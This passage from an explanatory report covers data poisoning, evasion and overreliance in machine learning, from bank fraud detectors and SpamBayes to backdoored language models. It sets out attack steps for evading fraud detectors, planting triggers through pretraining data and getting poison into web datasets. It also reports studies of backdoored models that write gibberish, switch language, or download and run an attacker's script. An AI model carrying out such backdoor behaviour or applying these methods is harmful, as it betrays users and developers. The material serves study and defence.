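# Data poisoning, evasion and human overreliance as threats specific to AI systems

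## The three threats and the security terms needed to describe them

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to detect fraud, mail providers to filter spam and hospitals to read scans. These systems fail in all the ways that ordinary software does, and they also have weaknesses of their own. Data poisoning is the insertion or alteration of training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. Evasion is changing an input so that a finished model gives the wrong output. Overreliance occurs when people working with a model accept a wrong output even though they could have found the error.

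### How a model learns, and where a fraud detector can fail

In supervised learning a developer starts from a training set: a list of past inputs, each with a label that gives the right answer. For a fraud detector the inputs are old payments and the labels are "fraud" or "legitimate". A learning algorithm then searches a family of possible functions for the one whose answers come closest to the labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the search as a minimisation:

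f* = the function f in F that makes Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) smallest

Here F is the family of functions, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a loss, a number that is typically zero when the function gets the example right and positive when it does not. The developer then uses f* on new inputs without labels. The learning stage is called training time, and the stage of use is called test time. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the later stage deployment in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

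A small loss on training examples predicts few mistakes on new inputs only if both come from the same source and are statistically alike. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker with some control over either the training examples or the later inputs can easily break it.

When a customer of a hypothetical bank orders a transfer, the bank receives a short record of the amount, time, recipient's account and internet address. The bank's software combines that record with the customer's history, such as the number of transfers in the past day or the average amount over the past month, and a model scores the combined record. Many firms then use the score to decide who looks at the payment. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*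 (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied a large online merchant whose scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The merchant's system approved everything under 500 (82.1% of transactions), rejected everything above 617 (3.2%) and sent the rest to human fraud analysts, who saw the score along with addresses, device details and the card's history. The hypothetical bank works the same way.

Poisoning attacks this detector through its training data. Fraud changes, so the bank retrains its model on recent payments. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, simulates an attack that exploits this retraining. The simulated fraudster sends transfers that imitate a victim's usual behaviour. Transfers that the detector passes enter the next training set as legitimate payments, and the retrained model tolerates slightly more, so the fraudster can raise the amounts. The fraudster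 doesn't need access to the bank's database, because the bank itself mislabels the transfers. When the fraudster had partial or no knowledge of the detector, 55% to 91% of the simulated attacks were eventually detected, but some lasted a couple of months, and the average theft ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 depending on the set-up.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, expect poisoning to matter little in fraud detection. They argue that outsiders generally cannot reach a bank's training set, and that even many fraudsters working together could hardly inject enough transactions to sway a model trained on so many. Paladini and colleagues' attack gets around the access problem, and it weakens the argument about volume because the attacker needs the model to fail only for the few customers being robbed. But they tested it by adding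 invented frauds to genuine bank records, so their results show that the attack can work and are little evidence of how often criminals try it. An insider could poison the data more directly. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, gives the example of flipping the labels that record whether selected borrowers defaulted, so that a credit model learns to approve risky loans.

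Evasion leaves the model alone and works on the payment. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, had their simulated attacker proceed as follows:

1. Infect a customer's device, or obtain the login by phishing, and read one month of past transfers (18 on average).
2. Train a stand-in model that imitates the bank's detector.
3. Draft fraudulent transfers with varying amounts and times, and run each through the stand-in.
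4. Send only those that the stand-in labels legitimate.

On about a million real transfers from 2012 to 2015, again with synthetic frauds added, 60% to 100% of the attempts went undetected, depending on the bank's detector.

Ordinary criminals carry out a cruder version without a stand-in model. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes a payment history in which a rejected buyer returned with a new card on the same device, then changed both card and device after another rejection, while the internet address stayed the same. In this history's cluster, the median time between a rejection and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere.

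The remaining threat is overreliance by the human reviewer. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) followed a European bank that was testing a model on money-laundering alerts, which are similar to fraud alerts. In one arrangement, the model closed the least suspicious alerts by itself. In another, it gave every alert a score from 1 to 100 that investigators could see while they worked, and the paper identified bias in their judgement as a problem. The evidence comes from observation and 23 interviews, so the paper gives no error rate. The bias is still easy to explain, because more than 90% of such alerts are false alarms. An investigator who trusts a low score will nearly always be right, and so gets little practice in noticing when a low score is wrong.

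### Threat, vulnerability, attack

Security engineers distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *The threats to our products*, an April 1999 memo by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg for Microsoft's product teams, defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is an action that a malicious intruder takes to exploit a vulnerability. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* extends the term beyond code to weaknesses in procedures and internal controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger. At the bank, theft by disguised transfer is a threat, retraining on unchecked payments is a vulnerability, and Paladini and colleagues' slow campaign is an attack.

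A threat model states what the defender protects, from whom, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carminati and colleagues tested attackers ranging from a "white-box" insider who knows everything about the detector to a "black-box" outsider who knows nothing about it and trains a substitute model on other data. Knowing more made little difference to the attacker's success until the knowledge was complete. Security researchers, including Barreno and colleagues, conventionally overestimate the attacker when in doubt, but this can make threat models unrealistic. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. They found that every commonly studied attack was relevant to some real systems, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more training data,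 or can make more queries to the model, than companies allow outsiders.

Defenders usually try to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which security people call the triad. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, defines all three. Confidentiality means that data reach only the people who should have them. Integrity means that only appropriate people change data and system resources, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means that systems are ready when needed and perform acceptably.

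Kohnfelder and Garg's memo also introduced STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials form the name. For each part of a system, designers ask which of the six apply. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), with examples from the bank. The last column, from Hernan and colleagues, gives the property each threat violates.

| Category | Meaning | At the bank | Property violated |
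|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | Logging in with a stolen password | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changing something without authority | Editing a stored payment record | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Disavowing a transaction | Denying a transfer one did order | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Viewing something without authority | Reading another customer's statements | Confidentiality |
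| Denial of service | Degrading a service | Flooding the payment server | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A clerk acquiring administrator rights | Authorization |

### The first taxonomy of attacks on learning systems

By 2006 researchers had described some ways to fool particular learning systems, but nobody had set out the full range of attacks. Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did so by sorting attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their example.

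*Influence* describes when the attacker acts. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack looks for weaknesses in the finished model, through probing or offline analysis, without altering training.

*Security violation* refers to the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack produces false negatives, meaning hostile inputs that the model classifies as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors of every sort that the system becomes effectively unusable. In 2010 the same group narrowed the definition of availability attacks slightly, tying them mainly to false positives, where the model blocks harmless inputs.

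*Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks, which aim at one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim to cause any error in a broad class. The group treated this axis as a continuous scale.

Two options on each axis make eight classes. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the detector to pass transfers to one chosen account | Train it to block one chosen shop |
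| Causative, indiscriminate | Train it to pass some fraud, no matter which | Train it into so many errors that the bank switches it off |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one particular fraudulent transfer | Find harmless payments that get one customer blocked |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any fraudulent transfer that the detector passes | Find harmless payments that get many customers blocked |

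Poisoning covers all four causative cells of the table. Evasion, in its usual sense, falls in the exploratory integrity cells. To evade a model, an attacker alters an input, often very slightly, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues keep the same division by stage in NIST's current taxonomy, but real campaigns can involve both stages. Paladini and colleagues' fraudster has to evade the detector before any poisoning can happen. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. It also involves both stages, since the attacker must corrupt the training data and later supply the trigger.

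The Berkeley group recognized early that models that keep learning are especially vulnerable to attack. Continuous retraining lets a detector adapt to changing conditions, but it also gives an adversary repeated chances to influence the result, and a gradual causative attack may be hard to notice. A bank cannot avoid this risk just by stopping retraining, because its detector would fall behind new kinds of fraud.

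The term "integrity" can mislead because the taxonomy uses it differently from the triad, where it concerns who may change data. Barreno and colleagues count a disguised fraudulent transfer that gets past the detector as an integrity violation, even though the fraudster has altered no stored records or code. Their reason is that a hostile input has passed a barrier meant to stop it. Later authors classify the attacks differently. Grosse and colleagues put poisoning under availability because they see its aim as lowering a model's overall accuracy, and they put backdoors and evasion under integrity. Lunghi and colleagues treat both poisoning and evasion as integrity attacks. The 2006 scheme is more useful here because it allows poisoning to violate either integrity or availability.

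Attacks that extract private training data from a model, or copy the model itself, breach confidentiality and form a further class.

### Overreliance and automation bias

That table has no cell for overreliance. Psychologists and engineers studied it well before language models existed, and they define it by what a person does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe it as adopting a wrong output or delegating a task that one should not delegate. They distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, an analyst may distrust the fraud score but follow it anyway because forty cases are waiting.

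Overreliance also requires that the person could have found the error. An analyst overrelies on the model if they approve a fraudulent payment because of its low fraud score, even though the screen also shows a delivery address unconnected to the cardholder. If nothing available to the analyst would have exposed the fraud, the approval is a model failure rather than overreliance.

The opposite mistake is underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) places the goal between the two, where people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. High agreement with an accurate model does not prove that people can do this. An analyst who approves everything an accurate model recommends will usually be right but will catch none of its mistakes.

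Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other evidence, is one cause of this behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring found that it leads people to miss problems the system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice, and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Ibrahim and colleagues list other causes, including complacency, interfaces that offer no pause for checking, and employers who treat the system as an authority.

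Barreno and colleagues' axes describe when an attacker acts, which error the attacker wants and how selective the attacker is. Overreliance does not require an attacker. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. Nobody had tampered with the model or its input, and nobody stood to gain. This is not an attack, but it is a threat in Kohnfelder and Garg's terms, which include occurrences that are not malicious.

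An attacker can still profit from a reviewer's habit of following the score. That habit is a weakness in an internal control, which fits NIST's definition of a vulnerability. A fraudster's disguised transfer that lands in the review band still needs approval, and a reviewer who defers to a reassuring score will approve it. If the bank then trains its next model on its reviewers' verdicts, the approved fraud enters the training set labeled "legitimate".

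## Poisoning a spam filter so that it blocks legitimate mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) showed that a sender could ruin an email filter just by sending it spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley, several of whom had also written the 2006 taxonomy, attacked SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads. Most earlier attacks on spam filters disguised spam so that it would get through. This one trained the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so that it blocked legitimate mail. In the taxonomy's terms, it is a causative availability attack. Like other filters of its generation, SpamBayes worked by counting words, so the attack can be followed with simple arithmetic.

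A spammer might poison a filter to make it block so much real mail that users switch it off. A dishonest contractor might do so to get a rival's bid sent to the customer's spam folder.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a forerunner of this idea. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

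Nelson and colleagues assume an attacker with modest powers, who can write any message body but has little control over the headers. The victim retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail that arrives, and the filter always learns the attack messages as spam. This limits the attacker, but it also means that careful labeling is no defence, because a person sorting the mail by hand would correctly mark every attack message as spam. Paladini and colleagues' fraudster, by contrast, needed the bank to mislabel the poisoned transfers.

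### How SpamBayes scores a word

The filter first gives each word a raw score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(w) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word w, and b is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A word that has appeared in only one or two messages would get an extreme score on very little evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the raw score towards a default:

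f(w) = (s·x + n·P(w)) / (s + n)

Here x is the default score, n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s is the weight given to the default, measured in messages. The default matters less for words that appear in more training messages.

Suppose a word appears in 10 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 1,000 spam messages. Its raw score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.010), or about 0.09. The attacker then sends 20 messages containing the word, about 1% of the data, and the filter learns them as spam. The word has now appeared in 21 of 1,020 spam messages, a fraction of about 0.0206, which raises its raw score to about 0.67. Smoothing barely helps, because every attack message also increases n, which gives the false raw score more weight. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the smoothed score rises from 0.125 to 0.67.

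The attack raises the scores of rare words most. The raw score of a surname that has appeared in one legitimate message and no spam rises from 0 to 0.95 after the same 20 messages. The score of a common word found in 300 legitimate and 100 spam messages rises only from 0.25 to 0.28.

SpamBayes gives each message a score from 0 to 1 by taking up to 150 words whose own scores are furthest from 0.5 and combining those scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. A message with ten informative words, each scoring 0.09, gets a message score very close to 0. If all ten word scores rise to 0.67, the message score rises to about 0.84 and the filter labels the message unsure. Nelson and colleagues consider this nearly as bad as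 a false alarm, since a user who has to search a folder of unsure mail gets little benefit from the filter.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word to an attack message does not weaken the effect of the others. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every word that might appear in it. No real message can hold every possible string of characters, so Nelson and colleagues tried the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts, a list that includes slang and common misspellings. They also simulated the ideal attack with every possible word.

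The researchers built their test inboxes from a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on the mail of the energy company Enron with spam added. In the main test, they trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured how much new legitimate mail it misclassified. They repeated this with attack messages at six levels, from 0.1% to 10% of the training set. At 1%, or 101 messages, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, and the researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter.

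Barreno and colleagues reported a more detailed breakdown in 2010, again with 1% poisoning but with inboxes of about 1,000 messages. The Usenet attack did more damage in this test, causing the filter to mark 53% of legitimate mail as unsure or spam.

| Training data | Legitimate mail delivered | Marked unsure | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
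| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it is, because it counts messages and the attack emails are very long. When the Aspell attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as all the original mail.

The focused attack aims to block one chosen future message and needs no such bulk. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to be in that message. The dishonest contractor, for example, would use the names of rival firms, their products and their staff. These names are also rare words, whose scores are the easiest to shift.

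To test this, Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word in them. With 300 attack messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. When the attacker added 100 messages and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The attack was stronger in the 2010 experiments. At 1% poisoning, with half the words guessed, only 5.8% of targets reached the inbox as legitimate mail.

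### Rejecting harmful messages and moving the thresholds

The first defence Nelson and colleagues tried was Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before adding a new message to the training set, the defender trains one small filter with it and another without it, then tests both on a quiz set of messages whose labels are known. If the message makes the filter noticeably worse, the defender rejects it.

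In the first trial, each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly delivered messages in a 50-message quiz set by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two perfectly. The training sets had only 20 messages, but Barreno and colleagues repeated the trial with larger sets and RONI again caught every dictionary message. It also discarded about 3% of harmless training mail. When there was no attack, this lowered the share of legitimate mail delivered from 97% to 95% and raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary spam also makes the filter less accurate.

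RONI did much less against the focused attack:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets delivered without RONI | Targets delivered with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A focused attack makes the filter more likely to misjudge one future message. The quiz set probably contains nothing like that message, so the filter's quiz results hardly change. RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in these unoptimized tests. Barreno and colleagues warned that it might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which can seem to harm the filter even when they aren't part of an attack.

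The second defence leaves the poison in the training set and changes the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so legitimate messages may still score lower than spam even when both score too high. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half the mail, scored the other half, and used those scores to set new thresholds. The filter then never marked legitimate mail as spam, and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even at 1% poisoning, so the user still had to sort spam by hand.

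Neither test involved an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker could change the size or wording of the messages to escape inspection, but chose not to pursue the resulting arms race between attack and defence.

Spammers seem to have been slow to use the attack. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, wrote that it closely resembled the 2004 work, which he co-wrote, and that he had not seen spammers try it in the four years since. He suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message. In a dictionary attack, an attacker who could then fit only a tenth of the dictionary into each message would need ten times as many messages to shift every word's score equally far. The limit would do little against a focused attack, whose messages are already short.

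Later attackers poisoned spam filters mostly to get spam delivered. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Unlike the Berkeley attacker, these spammers could choose labels, because Gmail used its users' reports as training data.

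### From counting words to calculating the poison

An attacker can poison SpamBayes with a word list and no mathematics. Many other models do not treat their inputs separately, and the harm a poisoned example does depends on all the other examples. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to calculate a damaging example for one such model.

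A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that keeps as wide a gap as it can between them. Only the training examples at the edge of the gap, or on the wrong side of it, determine where the boundary goes. One well-placed false example can therefore shift it. To find that example, the attacker looks for the point x that makes this sum as large as possible:

L(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ·f(xₖ))

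The sum runs over a separate set of examples xₖ that the attacker holds, with labels yₖ of +1 or −1, and f is the model after training on the original data plus x. Each term is zero when the model gets an example right with room to spare, and grows as the model gets it more wrong. The difficulty is that f changes whenever x does. Biggio and colleagues solved this by working out how the trained model responds to a very small movement of x, which gives the direction in which L rises fastest. The attack then proceeds as follows:

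1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Add it to the training data and update the model.
3. Move the example a small step in the direction that increases L.
4. Repeat the last two steps until L stops rising appreciably.

They tried this on images of handwritten digits, with models trained on 100 images to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they showed, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting image, with only its label flipped, did much less harm than the final one. The calculation gradually distorted a 7 labeled as a 1 until its lower part resembled a 1.

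One image in 100 is again 1% of the data, but the experiment is best read as a worst case, because this attacker is far more powerful than the one who sent dictionaries to SpamBayes. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm and can choose the label. They called knowing the training data generally unrealistic, though an attacker might substitute similar data, and pointed out that the attacker can't choose the label when trusted people do the labeling. The results also varied a good deal between runs because the training sets were so small.

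*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by Paudice and colleagues that calculates which existing labels to flip. The attack multiplied the error on a standard spam dataset by 4.5. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the gradient calculation to neural networks, but each poisoned example took a lot of computation to produce.

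### How well later defences work against indiscriminate poisoning

Defenders have had some success against indiscriminate poisoning, such as the dictionary attack, when the model is simple. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) protects a word-counting filter by letting it learn two kinds of spam instead of one. The attack messages in its tests were as long as normal spam, so a length limit would not have stopped them. But their words came from legitimate mail, so the filter placed almost all of them in the second group, and what it had learned about real spam stayed intact. Accuracy stayed around 90% at attack strengths that ruined the standard filter. Attack messages that included more typical spam words would presumably be harder to separate.

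Against calculated poison, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites a defence that reduces the damage to linear classifiers, including the simplest support vector machines, by looking for outliers (training examples far from the rest). On the SpamBayes work, it repeats the 2008 conclusion that RONI blocks dictionary attacks completely but focused attacks remain hard to stop.

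Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and keeping a trusted set of examples that a model must classify correctly before release. The last two measures check the finished model, and they suit indiscriminate poisoning because the attack cannot succeed without making the model visibly worse. They do not identify the bad examples, however, and a gradual attack might still get past them.

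The problem is harder with large neural networks. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that these networks' training sets are too big and varied for anyone to inspect every example. RONI's method of retraining for each new example, already slow for a filter that counts words, would be impractically slow at that scale. Such networks can also memorize poisoned examples while performing well on everything else, so an accuracy check that detects indiscriminate poisoning can miss a backdoor.

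## Planting a hidden trigger in a language model with 250 documents

A backdoor can go undetected in an accuracy check because ordinary test data almost never contains the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the attack for neural networks. They were worried about developers who pay someone else to train a model, or who download a trained one and adapt it. A dishonest supplier could give these developers a network that did as well as any other on their own test examples but failed on inputs the supplier had chosen. Gu and colleagues built such a network to read handwritten digits.

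An attacker who never touches the training process can get the same result through the data:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a phrase or a small image patch, that rarely occurs by chance.
2. Choose a target behaviour, meaning what the model should do when it meets the trigger.
3. Write training examples in which the trigger leads to that behaviour, and get them into the training set.
4. Wait for the developer to train the model. The clean examples teach it to behave normally, and the poisoned ones teach it the exception.
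5. Put the trigger in front of the finished model at test time.

Language models learn in stages, and an attacker can poison the data used in any of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, most of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples that show it how to follow instructions and when to refuse. Developers usually control the fine-tuning data closely.

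### Training 72 models to test the number of documents

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, for example 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

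The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, so these training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through each training set and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

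Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen word fragments. The goal was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

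perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives the i-th token after reading those before it. A text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had noticeably degraded.

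The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. It worked at every model size with 250, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected.

### Why a constant count differs from a constant percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with the number of tokens an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the training data. The last row uses a hypothetical training set far larger than any in the study.

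| Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a bigger training set only gives the attacker more places to hide the same 250. An attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest if success depended on their percentage of the training data, and big training sets would then be a defence in themselves. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also learn more from each example, so the two effects offset each other.

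An attack can need far more than 250 poisoned examples. In another experiment, the team took a half-trained open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after three invented Latin words. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they filled whole batches with poisoned examples (a batch is the group of examples a model processes between updates, here 1,024), the attack took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples. Concentrating the poisoned examples makes the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

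The count mattered most in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it refused harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas would fit the data as well, so the exact figures matter less than how little they change with the size of the set. They ran a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with the switch to German as the target behaviour. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

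### Larger models, worse behaviour and later training

Gibberish is easy to measure and does little damage, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a dangerous behaviour, downloading and running a script from the attacker's website, on smaller models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. One of the triggers was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user might type without the attacker's involvement.

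When the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about half a million documents, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained such a path. It ran the command on 50.9% of individual tries. A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5% in 32 tries and 1.8% per try. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs.

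This behaviour therefore took far more poison than gibberish did. Hu and colleagues' results also don't fit neatly with the idea that the same number of poisoned documents works at any model size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ran the command on 20.8% of prompts, while the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more clean text, did so on 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain the gap. When poison was a fixed 0.1% of the training data, success rose steadily with model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning than one with 1.5 billion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison also changes as pretraining proceeds.

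A pretraining backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives later fine-tuning, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Souly and colleagues further trained their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on Pythia. But this training directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted could do the same only by luck. Hu and colleagues' clean fine-tuning did not address the planted behaviour, and the backdoor survived nearly unchanged. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), backdoors that made a model write insecure code survived safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites that study and concludes that how an attacker trains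 a backdoor affects whether it lasts.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found nearly the opposite for a milder kind of poison, which taught models to favour one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, without a trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the chosen brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning reduced it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. A rule tied to a trigger may last longer because ordinary fine-tuning examples never activate it, but no experiment here compares the two kinds of poison under the same training.

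### Getting poisoned text into the training data

Souly and colleagues placed the poison in the training data themselves, but an outsider would need a way to get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes one for image datasets. Many of these datasets are too big to pass around, so the publisher releases a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and developers download the images themselves. Some of the addresses belong to lapsed domains. An attacker can buy such a domain and serve different images from the same addresses, without any change to the list. Carlini and colleagues found that buying lapsed domains would give an attacker control of a modest part of many popular datasets, but they saw no sign that anyone was doing this at the time.

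Graf and colleagues studied a cheaper route, the comment sections under web pages. They worked out the chance that a comment placed on a random page ends up in a training set by multiplying three estimates. About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned carried comments. When software extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality used to build Dolma 3, a public training set:

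0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final data, an attacker would therefore have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, and real sites may block more bots than can be detected from the page code.

Souly and colleagues' attack also might not work with 250 such pages, because the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in their study were long and mostly gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

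### Does the Pravda network affect chatbots?

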